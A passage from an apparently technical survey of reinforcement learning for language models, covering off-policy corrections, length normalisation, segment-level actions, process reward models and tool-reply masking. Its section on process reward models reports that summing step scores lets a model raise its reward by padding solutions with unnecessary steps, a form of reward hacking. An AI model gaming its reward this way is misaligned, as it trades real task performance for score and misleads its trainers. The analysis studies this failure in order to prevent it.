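where τ is the strength of the penalty. The condition holds whichever policy sampled the two responses, so a trainer can aim for it without an importance weight. The analysis does not guarantee that the resulting updates improve the policy or converge.

### Correcting the state distribution

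Three papers from 2026 deal with the change in states in different ways. CTPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses the prefix product directly. The logarithm of this product is a sum of t terms, so the logarithm's standard deviation should grow with √t, and measurements during training confirmed this. A fixed clipping range therefore clips late tokens more often. With limits of 0.5 and 5, the share of clipped tokens was near zero early in a response and up to 20 per cent late in it. CTPO instead widens the range with position, using limits of e^(−0.025√t) and e^(0.05√t), which kept the share at roughly 5 to 10 per cent throughout. In the 1,000-token example, CTPO clips from token 26 onwards.

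The experiments used two Qwen3 models, trained on about 40,000 maths problems. The models could run Python code, with up to five turns and 8,000 tokens per rollout. The scores are averages over four competition benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.2 | 54.6 |
| GSPO | 47.7 | 55.5 |
| CTPO with a fixed range | not reported | 55.7 |
| CTPO | 51.4 | 58.8 |

For the larger model, the prefix product with a fixed clipping range scored barely higher than GSPO, so almost all of the improvement came with position-dependent clipping. Most of that gain was on one benchmark, AIME 2025, where the score rose from 55.5 to 65.0. Scores on the other three rose by less than 2 points each. These results are weak evidence that correcting the state distribution matters in itself.

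TAPO, the method of Cai and colleagues, takes the t-th root of the same prefix product, which gives a geometric mean. A geometric mean varies less as it includes more terms, so TAPO narrows the clipping range with position, from 0.2 at the first token to about 0.0004. The two methods move their limits in opposite directions because the spread of the logarithm grows as √t for a product but shrinks as 1/√t for a geometric mean.

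Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths and on code, with responses of up to 20,000 tokens and eight updates per batch. The maths averages were 27.7 for GRPO, 35.1 for GSPO and 41.0 for TAPO, and the code averages were 52.4, 53.7 and 58.6 in the same order. RIPO, an earlier method from some of the same researchers that uses token ratios with a different clipping rule, scored 40.5 on maths and 57.2 on code. The state correction probably explains little of TAPO's lead over GRPO, because RIPO has no such correction and came within 0.5 points of TAPO on maths.

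TAPO's ablations also conflict with CTPO's success. In those ablations, training with the raw prefix product was highly unstable, and removing extreme ratios did not prevent collapse. CTPO trained stably with the same product, but its responses were less than half as long and its limits widened along the response. Taking the t-th root makes TAPO stable but removes most of the correction. In the 1,000-token example, the exact correction for the last token is about 21,000, whereas TAPO's is 1.01. TAPO uses the whole prefix to decide which tokens to clip, but hardly changes the weight of the rest.

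Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, keep the token ratio and discard responses that have drifted too far. They give a bound on the error that token ratios leave:

$$|J(\pi)-\mathcal L_\mu(\pi)|\le 2A_{\max}\Big(\sum_t\varepsilon_t\Big)^2$$

J is the expected reward of the current policy π, and 𝓛_μ is what the token objective estimates from samples of an older policy μ. A_max is the largest advantage, and ε_t is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' next-token distributions at position t. If ε_t is 0.001 everywhere, the bound is 0.02 × A_max for 100 tokens and 2 × A_max for 1,000. The bound therefore guarantees little for long responses unless the policies are extremely close.

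FlashREINFORCE estimates the average drift per token from the sampled tokens' probabilities and drops the whole response if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Hu and colleagues argue that dropping single tokens would not help, because the remaining tokens would still follow a prefix from the old policy. With this filter, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained asynchronously on samples about four updates old improved from 21.7 to 33.7 per cent on AIME 2024 and 2025 over 6,000 updates. Without the filter, accuracy stopped improving after about 4,000 updates. Masking individual tokens instead led to collapse near update 1,200.

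They had first tried filtering on the geometric mean of the ratios, with limits of 0.999 and 1.001. This rejected up to 99 per cent of the data, and training collapsed. GSPO's published range is even narrower, so copying it into a pipeline with older samples is risky.

### Dividing by the length of the response

GRPO and GSPO both divide each response's contribution by its number of tokens, so switching from one to the other still leaves longer wrong answers with a smaller penalty per token. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer.

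The division changes the objective even when all samples are fresh. With a baseline b, the average gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{R-b}{|y|}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

This is the REINFORCE gradient for a reward of (R − b)/|y| instead of R. With b = 0.5, a correct answer gets +0.005 at 100 tokens and +0.0005 at 1,000, and a wrong answer gets the negative of these values. Training therefore favours shorter answers among the correct ones and longer answers among the wrong ones. The baseline normally cancels on average, but here it changes the expected gradient because it is divided by the length of each response.

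Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this length bias in GRPO. They suggest it may explain part of the growth in response length that others had read as a sign of better reasoning. They also found the same division by response length in several popular implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code.

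*RL in Name Only* (2025) found a similar pattern outside reinforcement learning. A supervised method trained on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than one trained only on correct responses. Negative examples therefore seem to cause much of the increase in length.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, Dr. GRPO, removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) writes the result as a plain sum over tokens, with the reward minus the group mean as the advantage. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, offers another remedy: it adds up the token losses of the whole group and divides by the group's total number of tokens. DAPO calls this a token-level loss, but the name refers only to the averaging, since GRPO also has a ratio for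 every token.

The table compares the three rules on wrong answers with an advantage of −1, in a group totaling 2,000 tokens. It omits constant factors, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Rule | Each token, 100-token answer | Each token, 1,000-token answer | Whole answer, 100 and 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.01 | −0.001 | −1 and −1 |
| Dr. GRPO | −1 | −1 | −100 and −1,000 |
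| DAPO | −0.0005 | −0.0005 | −0.05 and −0.5 |

Dr. GRPO restores the correct expected gradient for fresh samples, but it makes long responses contribute more to each update, which also adds noise. DAPO keeps the size of the update steadier, but a token's weight depends on the lengths of the other responses in its group. Neither balances correct and incorrect responses as GRPO does. Suppose a correct answer has 100 tokens, a wrong one has 1,000, and their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. GRPO gives the two answers equal and opposite total weights. DAPO gives them 50/1,100 and −500/1,100, or about +0.05 and −0.45, so the update mostly pushes probabilities down.

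Experiments give conflicting evidence about which rule is best. Liu and colleagues report that Dr. GRPO stopped wrong answers from growing ever longer and maintained reasoning performance. In the Qwen team's 30-billion-parameter runs, dividing by length lowered performance. The DAPO team had observed that very long responses often contained gibberish or repetition, which GRPO's averaging punished too weakly. When they added their token-level loss to a 32-billion-parameter model's training, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose only from 41 to 42 per cent, but they say training became more stable and response length grew more healthily.

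FlashREINFORCE instead averages within each response, as GRPO does. When Hu and colleagues switched it to averaging over all tokens, 45.3 per cent of responses were hitting the length limit within 150 updates. One difference from DAPO is that FlashREINFORCE samples one response per prompt and subtracts a baseline, the mean reward of a batch of different prompts, whose responses can vary greatly in length. GRPO and DAPO compare responses to the same prompt, which are often similar in length, so the length imbalance is smaller. DAPO had also introduced a penalty for overlong responses before it changed the averaging.

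*λ-GRPO* (2025) describes the fixes in DAPO and Dr. GRPO as heuristic and proposes learning the token weighting instead. Until there is better evidence, practitioners should choose the length rule together with the baseline and any length penalty.

### Warning signs in training logs

A mismatch in units often appears in other measurements before the reward falls. After Hu and colleagues changed the averaging, nearly half the responses were reaching the length limit while the reward had barely moved. It therefore helps to log the share of truncated responses and the average lengths of correct and incorrect responses separately. If incorrect responses keep getting longer while correct ones don't, division by length is a likely cause. If the truncated share rises soon after a change to averaging over all tokens, the total weights of positive and negative responses may be out of balance. A trainer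 can check this by adding up the weights of each group in a batch.

The share of tokens clipped shows whether the clipping range suits the ratio. GSPO's range would clip almost every token that had moved in the direction of its advantage if it were applied to token ratios, while GRPO's range would clip almost nothing if it were applied to a geometric mean. No single share is normal, since GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO in a run that went well. The share at each position is more informative. If it rises steadily along the response, the trainer is probably applying a fixed range to a product of token ratios.

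Token ratios alone can fail to show that the states are drifting. In GRPO runs, Cai and colleagues found that token ratios stayed fairly stable along the response while the prefix product moved steadily away from 1. A trainer can log the prefix product at a few positions without using it in the loss.

Detecting a sampler–trainer mismatch requires comparing the two engines with the same weights, before any update. Zheng and colleagues log the average of log(μ_old/π_old) over the sampled tokens, which estimates the KL divergence between the engines. They report that a sharp rise in this estimate often accompanies collapse. If the estimate rises while the staleness ratios remain near 1, clipping those ratios more strictly will not fix the problem, because those ratios don't include the difference between the engines.

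## Segments, reasoning steps and hidden vectors as actions

Segments, such as phrases or single steps of an argument, are longer than a token and shorter than the whole response. One reason to treat them as actions is that fewer decisions then separate each action from the reward. Cutting a 200-token response into 10-token segments means dividing credit for the final score among 20 actions instead of 200. The model still samples each segment one token at a time.

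The other reason is that longer units carry more meaning. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 contains fragments such as "Brit" and "cod". Such a token's contribution depends on the tokens after it, but a reward model that processes text from left to right has to score it before processing them.

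### Options and macro actions

Reinforcement learning researchers grouped actions long before language models existed. An *option*, or *macro action*, is a routine that runs for several steps. It has a policy to follow, a set of states where it can start and a condition for stopping. In the dice game, "keep rolling until the total is at least 6" is an option. It can start at any total below 6, and the number of rolls varies. A problem whose actions take varying amounts of time is called a semi-Markov decision process.

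*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language models. The policy is the model's usual next-token distribution, and an option may start after any text, so the only choice left is when an option stops. A segment's importance ratio is the product of its token ratios, as it is for a whole response. Its advantage is the sum of its token advantages if the value function is exact. Segments of one token give ordinary PPO, and a single segment covering the whole response gives the contextual bandit.

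If exact token values were available, grouping would only add noise, as it does for whole responses in the toy model. It can help in practice because critics are poor at distinguishing one prefix from the next.

### Where to cut the text

The rules in use differ in the information they need.

| Rule | Where a segment ends | What determines the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | After n tokens | The text so far |
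| Random length | After 2, 3, 5 or 10 tokens, in shuffled order | The text so far and a random draw |
| Syntax | At the edge of a short phrase in a parse tree | The finished response |
| Perplexity | Before a token that would raise the segment's perplexity | The next token |
| Entropy | Where the next-token distribution has an entropy above a cutoff | The text so far |
| Reward jump | Where the score for a token differs sharply from the one before | The next token and its score |
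| Step delimiter | At a line break or punctuation mark | The text so far |

Chai and colleagues test the first four rules. Yin and colleagues use the entropy rule, which is based on the idea that a model can predict the middle of a phrase more confidently than the start of a new one. A cut that depends on later text is not strictly an option's stopping condition, because the current state does not determine it, but a trainer can still use it to assign credit after the response ends.

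Cutting where the score jumps is the proposal of Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Segment-level Reward*. They argue that punctuation misses the important tokens, while separate rewards for every token are too noisy. They write the total error of a segmentation as

$$\text{error}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t\in S_k}(r_t-r_k)^2+c^2K$$

where K is the number of segments, S_k is the k-th segment, r_t is the true reward of token t, r_k is the reward given to the whole segment, and c² is the noise added by scoring one segment. Suppose four tokens have true rewards of 1, 1, −1 and −1, each segment gets the average of its tokens, and c² is 0.5.

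| Segmentation | Error from averaging | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One segment | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Two, cut in the middle | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two, cut after the first token | 2.67 | 1 | 3.67 |
| Four | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Where a response is cut into segments matters as much as how many cuts are made. The right places are hard to find because nobody knows the true token rewards. Li and colleagues' method finds boundaries from token scores, the same noisy signal that they criticise. It uses separate thresholds for switching up and down to avoid cutting too often.

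They then train only on segments whose reward has the same sign as the reward for the whole response. A good passage in a rejected response, for example, gets no update. With PPO, DPO and rejection sampling on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, they report win rates about 10 points higher than without the method, and an average gain of 1.3 per cent on standard benchmarks. Because the masking also changes which tokens the model trains on, these gains cannot be attributed to segment length alone.

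### Token, segment, sentence and response rewards compared

Yin and colleagues compare four units under PPO. For each unit, they train a reward model on preferences between whole responses, then use it to train the language model. Their segments start wherever the entropy of the original model's next-token distribution exceeds 1.75, or 2.0 for Llama. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 (AE) and win rates on Arena-Hard (AH).

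| Unit | Phi-3-mini, AE | Phi-3-mini, AH | Phi-3.1-mini, AE | Phi-3.1-mini, AH | Llama-3-8B, AE | Llama-3-8B, AH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 18.89 | 25.1 | 14.93 | 14.5 | 16.31 | 10.4 |
| Response | 27.05 | 31.3 | 19.39 | 19.5 | 21.20 | 18.7 |
| Sentence | 25.56 | 32.8 | – | – | – | – |
| Segment | 31.05 | 34.0 | 26.19 | 28.5 | 25.11 | 30.4 |
| Token | 27.82 | 27.2 | 22.48 | 23.2 | 23.84 | 26.0 |

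Segments did best on both benchmarks with all three models. Yin and colleagues also conclude that finer units do not always help, because on Phi-3-mini neither sentences nor tokens beat whole responses on both benchmarks. But that conclusion depends on one model, and on the other two, token rewards beat response rewards on both benchmarks. Token rewards also gave the best result on GSM8K, a school maths test, where Phi-3-mini scored 87.3 with tokens, 86.7 with segments, 84.1 with sentences and 77.8 with responses.

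Yin and colleagues call the segment the action, but the five questions have mixed answers for their training loop. Their code splits each segment's reward evenly among its tokens and passes the result to standard PPO software, which treats each token as an action. The response-level and token-level reward models also use the same code, with the entropy cutoff set to 1,000 and 0 respectively. The experiment therefore compares units of reward while keeping the token as the unit of the policy update.

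Other details of the reward had larger effects than the choice of unit. The reward model learns to rank responses by their average segment score, whereas PPO maximizes the sum. Without a correction, a response with four segments scoring 0.8 each (3.2 in total) would get more reward than one with two segments scoring 1.0 each (2.0 in total), although its average is lower. Yin and colleagues therefore take each segment's score, subtract the mean score at that relative position in a response, and divide by the spread there. When they instead used the mean and spread of the last segment's score for every segment, Phi-3-mini's AlpacaEval score fell from 31.05 to 20.30, well below the result for whole-response rewards.

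The placement of the reward within a segment also mattered. Giving it all to one position, with zeros elsewhere, lowered the AlpacaEval score to 25.98 but raised Arena-Hard to 39.1 and made responses longer. A reward model apparently has to be trained on the units it will score, since using one trained on whole responses to score segments gave only 14.39 on AlpacaEval, below the untrained model.

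### Macro actions inside the PPO update

MA-PPO, a method from Chai and colleagues, makes the opposite change. It keeps an ordinary reward model, which scores the finished response, but computes PPO's ratios and advantages for each segment. Segments are five tokens long by default for preference tasks. The first three rows below give average scores from the reward model, and the last gives the percentage of programming problems solved on the first attempt.

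| Task | PPO, 2B | MA-PPO, 2B | PPO, 7B | MA-PPO, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summaries | 0.84 | 1.41 | 1.90 | 2.47 |
| HH dialogue | 1.31 | 1.55 | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| WebGPT questions | −0.62 | −0.60 | −0.61 | −0.56 |
| APPS programming | 4.92 | 5.45 | 6.98 | 9.48 |

MA-PPO also reached PPO's final reward on summaries 1.7 to 2 times faster, and it still outperformed PPO with a 27-billion-parameter model. Human judges preferred its summaries to PPO's in 74 per cent of comparisons at 2 billion parameters and 69 per cent at 7 billion. For dialogue, the figures were 52 and 56 per cent. Each figure comes from only 50 examples, so the dialogue results are consistent with no difference between the methods. The programming result is more reliable, because the test set has 5,000 problems and a program checks the answers.

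Splitting text at meaningful boundaries instead of at fixed lengths made little difference. For the smaller model on summaries, fixed segments of five tokens scored 1.40, syntactic phrases 1.37 and perplexity-based segments 1.27. Phrases scored slightly higher than fixed segments in dialogue (1.64 against 1.55) and in programming (5.56 per cent against 5.45 per cent for segments of ten tokens). Fixed segments achieved most of the gain over PPO, so the gain seems to depend on having fewer decisions rather than on using units that carry meaning.

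When the critic is nearly flat, GAE shrinks an action's advantage by a factor of λ for every later action, so having fewer actions also reduces the shrinkage. Chai and colleagues set λ to 0.95. A preferred summary averages 35 tokens, so with tokens as actions, the first token's advantage shrinks to 0.95^34, or 17 per cent of its full size. With segments of five tokens, only six actions follow the first, and its advantage keeps 74 per cent of its size. For a program of 203 tokens, the average length in APPS, the first action keeps 0.003 per cent of its advantage with tokens and 36 per cent with segments of ten.

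Much of MA-PPO's gain could therefore come from weaker shrinkage. Setting λ to 1 in ordinary PPO also weakens shrinkage, and that value worked best in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments. A PPO run at λ = 1 would separate the two explanations, but Chai and colleagues list only λ = 0.95 in their settings.

Two results make it harder to tell whether segment length itself has an effect. On summaries, treating the whole response as one segment gave the highest reward, but RLOO, which also treats the whole response as the action, scored 0.81, about the same as PPO. Dialogue did best with segments of ten tokens, and GPT-4 preferred summaries from the model trained with segments of five, so no length was best in every comparison. The 7-billion-parameter summary model also needed a weaker KL penalty (0.01 instead of 0.05) to train stably with MA-PPO, and a weaker penalty allows higher rewards whatever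 the action is.

MA-PPO's baseline is also flawed. The program computes a segment's value by averaging the critic's predictions over the segment's tokens. Later predictions depend on earlier tokens in the same segment, so the baseline depends on the action being evaluated. If the toy model's whole response is one segment and the critic is exact before each token, the baseline is 0.40 for responses that begin with a and 0.15 for those that begin with b. The average gradient for the log-odds of a as the first token is then 0.06 instead of the correct 0.12. A critic whose predictions barely change within each segment would cause little of this bias, but a more accurate critic could make it worse. Using only the prediction at the start of the segment avoids the problem.

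### Reasoning steps and process reward models

In mathematics, the natural segment is one step of the solution. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (Wang, 2025) describes this as an MDP in which the language model is the policy and each action is either the next step or the final answer. A *process reward model* (PRM), which is part of the environment, scores each step given the question and the earlier steps.

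This account assumes that a step can be judged before the rest of the solution exists. Li and colleagues give a counterexample from conversation: "A bee is a kind of fruit, which is incorrect". Cutting it at the comma leaves a false step, although the whole sentence is true. They found step scores less accurate than whole-response scores on general tasks such as writing articles. The assumption fits school mathematics better, but even there a solution may contain a wrong approach that a later step corrects.

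The total of the step scores must also reflect the intended goal. Wang proposes positive rewards for correct steps, negative rewards for incorrect ones and the largest reward for a correct final answer. Under this scheme, a model can increase its total reward by adding correct but unnecessary steps.

A related problem arises when the PRM's output is really a value. One way to label steps without human annotators is to sample several continuations from each step and record how many reach the right answer, as VinePPO does to estimate values. A PRM trained on these labels predicts the probability of eventual success. Wang's account leaves the distinction open, since it describes the PRM both as a reward and as a value function. If the trainer adds these probabilities up as though they were rewards, it counts the same progress again at every step. Consider two solutions to a problem that the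 model initially has a 50 per cent chance of solving:

| Way of combining the scores | Three steps, each scored 0.95 | Ten steps, each scored 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 2.85 | 8.00 |
| Sum of changes in score | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Lowest score | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Adding up the step scores favours the longer solution, although it is less likely to succeed. If the changes from one step to the next, which are the steps' advantages, are added up instead, the intermediate terms cancel and only the total progress remains. Taking the lowest score also removes the incentive to add steps. According to Yang and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues identified summation as a main cause of reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task better) with process reward models (PRMs). Defining the value as the lowest future reward substantially reduced reward hacking.

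Labels from sampled continuations also depend on the model that produced the continuations, so a step that a weak model could not build on successfully may be a good step for a stronger one. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which such labels were often worse than human ones, and combining the two improved label quality. Human labels don't depend on a particular model's continuations, but someone has to annotate every step.

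### Latent codes that a second network turns into text

An action can also be a compact code with no fixed wording. In the BWArea model and its successor CoLA, which Yang and colleagues describe, the policy picks such a code, called a *latent action*, and a second network, called a language world model, decodes it into tokens. The codes come from an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers which action would explain a change from one state to the next. For text, it infers a code from how the text continues.

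If reinforcement learning trains only the network that picks codes, that network is the policy and the decoder is part of the environment. The loss then contains the code's log-probability instead of the tokens'. If the decoder samples its output, the transition is random, whereas transitions in the token-level MDP are deterministic.

A fixed decoder limits the reward that training can achieve. Suppose code 1 makes the decoder write "ab" 80 per cent of the time and "aa" otherwise, while code 2 always makes it write "ba". In the toy model, a policy that picks code 1 with probability 0.6 has an expected reward of 0.48. The best policy always picks code 1 and gets 0.80. A higher expected reward would require changing the decoder or using better codes, whereas training on tokens could reach 1.

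These methods help by giving the model a smaller set of actions to explore than the full vocabulary, which has about 128,000 tokens in Llama 3. Yang and colleagues note that researchers have tested these methods only on models of moderate size, and they list larger models as an open question.

### Control vectors inside the network

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, move the action inside the network. They call their method *internal RL* and test it on navigation, not language. It has three stages:

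1. They train a sequence model to predict the next movement in recordings of expert agents. The recordings contain neither rewards nor descriptions of the agents' goals.
2. They freeze this model and train a second network, the metacontroller, to steer it. The metacontroller produces a code z, which a decoder turns into a matrix U. Halfway through the sequence model, U changes the activation vector e to e + Ue. A learned switch decides when to replace the current code, so one code can last for many movements. During this stage, the metacontroller sees the whole recording, including the future.
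3. They replace the part that needed the future with a policy that sees only past activations, and train this policy by reinforcement learning. Everything else stays fixed.

In the last stage, the action is the code. The environment includes the simulated world, the frozen sequence model, the decoder and the switch, so the policy doesn't control the individual movements or when it can choose again. In terms of options, the policy picks a routine that runs until the environment ends it.

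One test used a 7-by-7 grid with eight coloured cells. The agent had to visit 12 cells in a set order, while the recordings covered sequences of six. The other test used the "ant", a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints to control. It had to visit four coloured places, while its recordings covered three. The reward was 1 for completing the whole sequence and 0 otherwise.

When the pretrained model explored by sampling individual movements, it completed the new tasks about once in a million attempts, so GRPO had almost no successes to learn from. The grid task has six subgoals, each of which is one of four kinds. If every code reliably led to its subgoal, choosing codes at random would give the right order once in 4,096 (4^6) attempts. Internal RL reached a high success rate on both tasks, while GRPO and an earlier hierarchical method failed to do so within a million episodes.

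Two comparisons help explain the gain. When Kobayashi and colleagues made the metacontroller choose a new code at every movement, it started with a fairly high success rate but did not improve. Acting on activations therefore helped exploration, but learning also needed codes that lasted long enough to reduce the number of decisions. When they trained the sequence model and metacontroller together instead of freezing the sequence model, the codes no longer matched the subgoals and success stayed near zero.

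The codes were unreliable as routines, even in this simple world. Injecting a code for "go to blue" partway through an ant's run raised the rate of reaching blue only from 23 to 36 per cent.

These tasks consist of a few reusable parts that appear many times in the recordings, which favours the method. Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution because the setting was so controlled. They suggest testing the method next on reasoning in language models, where it is less clear that a solution divides into a small set of recurring routines.

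## Turns and tool calls as actions

An agent that searches the web, runs code or talks to a user does not write its whole output in one go. It writes a turn, something outside the model replies, and the model writes its next turn with the reply in front of it. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* sets out the process with h_t for the history before turn t:

$$a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t),\qquad o_{t+1}\sim P_{\text{env}}(\cdot\mid h_t,a_t),\qquad h_{t+1}=(h_t,a_t,o_{t+1})$$

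Here a_t is a complete turn and o_{t+1} is the reply. The next state is the old text plus both the turn and the reply, so it now includes text that the model did not write and often cannot predict. The problem is still sequential because the first turn affects the state in which the model chooses the second, which makes it an MDP rather than a bandit.

For example, an agent can answer a question at once and be right 40 per cent of the time, or it can search first. A search returns a useful page 70 per cent of the time. The agent is right 90 per cent of the time after a useful page and 20 per cent of the time after a useless one. A right answer earns a reward of 1, and the agent currently searches half the time.

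| Point in the episode | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Before the first turn | 0.545 |
| After the search request, before the reply | 0.69 |
| After a useful page | 0.90 |
| After a useless page | 0.20 |

Searching has an advantage of 0.69 − 0.545 = +0.145. Suppose the agent searches, gets a useful page and answers correctly. The reward minus the initial value is 0.455, of which the search contributes 0.145, the search engine's reply 0.21 and the answer 0.10. The 0.21 comes from chance in what the search engine returns, whereas in a single response the token advantages account for the whole difference. If the page is useless and the answer wrong, the difference is −0.545, and a trainer that copies this number to every turn discourages the search, even though searching was the right choice. The search engine's contribution averages to zero over many samples, but it adds noise that a single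 response does not have.

### Masking the reply

The training software can compute a probability for every token in the transcript, including those a search engine returned, so it could mistakenly treat those tokens as actions. The policy gradient excludes them because the environment's factors in a rollout's probability do not depend on the model's parameters θ. Trainers therefore mask these tokens, so they stay in the context but have no weight in the loss.

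Without the mask, the model gets a reward for the tool's behaviour. In the example, let the reply be one token, "useful" or "useless", and let q be the probability that the model itself gives to "useful". With the initial value of 0.545 as the baseline, the average gradient for the log-odds of "useful" after a search is

$$0.7(0.9-0.545)(1-q)+0.3(0.2-0.545)(-q)=0.249-0.145\,q$$

This is positive for every q up to 1. Training therefore pushes the model past the true figure of 0.7 towards certainty that its searches will succeed, even though the search engine gets no better. The baseline does not cancel on average here, as it would for tokens the model samples, because these tokens come from a different distribution. The false gradient can also damage the agent's own turns, which the same weights produce, and a retrieved page often has many more tokens than the query.

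Experiments mostly support this. *Search-R1* (2025), which trains models to query a search engine, reports more stable training and higher scores with masking for models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which replaces the real engine with a simulated one, reports an average score of 36.07 with masking and 34.53 without it across seven question-answering datasets, although the scores on two of them were identical. Omitting masking did much more damage in *Tool-Star* (2025), where one model uses several tools, and the reward soon collapsed to −1. *Tool-Star* suggests that feedback from several tools destabilizes training more than feedback from one.

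Text should be masked if the model did not sample it, whatever the text is about. *R-Search* (2025) masks the retrieved documents but trains on the evidence that the model writes from them, since the model samples that evidence itself. *SSRL* (2025) is harder to explain, because masking the "retrieved" information improved performance even though the model wrote it from memory. Those tokens are actions under the policy gradient, so masking them withholds credit for recalling a useful fact. The benefit must come from something else, perhaps lower noise, so it does not support the usual argument for masking.

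### Predicting the reply as a separate task

Masking removes the reply from the reward-weighted loss. A trainer can still teach the model to predict replies through ordinary next-token training, which uses no advantage and treats the reply as a target rather than an action.

Supervised training of agents normally uses only the expert's commands as targets. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) deliberately adds the terminal's output to the targets at this stage, before reinforcement learning starts, arguing that predicting the output requires anticipating what the command will do. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook of failed training runs, has a chapter on a masking bug that silently ruins this supervised stage.

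*ECHO* (2026) instead adds a prediction loss during reinforcement learning, and the loss's weight has to be small. At 0.1 the policy stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2 some runs collapsed into issuing commands with predictable, useless output. *ECHO* also leaves out the standard warnings about badly formatted commands, which the model memorized within about 60 steps.

Much of a terminal's output is noise that no model could predict, and cross-entropy loss produces the largest gradients on those tokens. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) replaces this loss, −log p, with 1 − p, where p is the probability of the observed token. This multiplies the gradient by p, so a token with a probability of 0.01 contributes a hundredth of the gradient it did before. The method also drops tokens that the model already predicts with confidence.

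### How much each turn counts

Suppose an agent's three turns have 400, 20 and 80 tokens and the same advantage. The trainer can average the loss over all 500 tokens, or average it within each turn and then across the three turns.

| | 400-token turn | 20-token turn | 80-token turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the token-averaged loss | 80% | 4% | 16% |
| Share of the turn-averaged loss | 33% | 33% | 33% |
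| Weight of one token, token-averaged | 1/500 | 1/500 | 1/500 |
| Weight of one token, turn-averaged | 1/1,200 | 1/60 | 1/240 |

The gradient of a turn's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so the policy gradient weights all tokens within a rollout equally. The 20-token turn's 4 per cent share follows from the policy gradient, even if that turn is the search query that decided the outcome. Averaging by turn divides each advantage by the turn's length, which creates the same length bias as dividing by the length of a response.

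Giving each turn an equal share of the loss also does not give it an equal share of the update. If the token gradients point in independent directions, the size of their sum grows with the square root of the turn's length. The 20-token turn then has 58 per cent of the total gradient size under turn-averaging and 13 per cent under token-averaging. Turn-averaging may reduce the noise from long turns, but experiments are needed to show whether that benefit outweighs the bias.

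Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Much, Then Where*, test a method called FACTOR that averages within each executable action. It first decides how much credit an action gets and then divides that credit among the action's tokens:

1. A small value network estimates the expected reward at each point between actions. Its training targets come from fresh continuations, four from each of two saved points in a rollout. An action's credit is the change in estimated value plus any immediate reward, and the credits add up to the rollout's advantage.
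2. A frozen copy of the policy sees the environment's reply and scores the action again. If the action's credit is positive, tokens that look more probable in hindsight get more of it. If the credit is negative, tokens that look less probable get more of the blame.
3. The token weights average 1 within each action, so the second step cannot change the action's total credit or its sign.

Reasoning and formatting tokens have a separate loss and keep the advantage of the whole rollout.

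With a 7-billion-parameter model, FACTOR's success rate was higher than that of the closest baseline, SERL, by 2.2 points on ALFWorld (household tasks in text), 2.4 on WebShop (online shopping) and 4.2 on ScienceWorld (laboratory tasks). SERL uses a similar hindsight copy but lets it change an action's total credit. FACTOR needed 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment. Most of the gain came from the first step, and removing it lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.5 points. Dividing credit among tokens helped on two of the three benchmarks.

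There is less evidence for the averaging rule itself. FACTOR beat SERL under both rules, and its lead on ScienceWorld was 1.4 points larger with averaging by action. Ma and colleagues claim only that their rule preserves an action's average credit, not the direction or size of its gradient.

### The few tokens that reach the environment

Most of an agent's turn is usually reasoning, and only a short command at the end reaches the environment. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* measured the command's share of generated tokens before training. It was 3.9 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and ranged from 2.6 to 15.3 per cent across four environments and several model sizes.

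The paper argues that the useful training signal is in those few command tokens. It measures a frozen reference model's uncertainty at each token and compares the average with how much the reward varies between rollouts of the same prompt. On Sokoban, the correlation was 0.537 for command tokens and about zero for reasoning tokens. Its method, ActFocus, therefore gives less weight to reasoning tokens and extra weight to uncertain command tokens. With PPO, the final success rate rose from 26.2 to 37.5 per cent on Sokoban with a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 16.2 to 81.4 per cent on Sudoku with a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

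The gains are large, but the correlation between uncertain commands and prompts with mixed outcomes does not show that reasoning tokens should get less credit. The reasoning often determines which command follows, and the policy gradient credits it for that. With GRPO, part of the gain at the end of training came from preventing a late decline that occurred under ordinary weighting. Cutting the weight of 96 per cent of the tokens could help simply by making the updates less noisy. A control that lowered the weight of randomly chosen tokens would help to separate the effect of less noise from the effect of giving reasoning less credit.

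### Training at both levels

A trainer can keep the turn as the unit of credit and still give its tokens different advantages. This is consistent only if the token-level and turn-level problems have the same objective. *Multiscale Policy Optimization* proves that they do if both have the same rewards and stopping rules and neither uses discounting.

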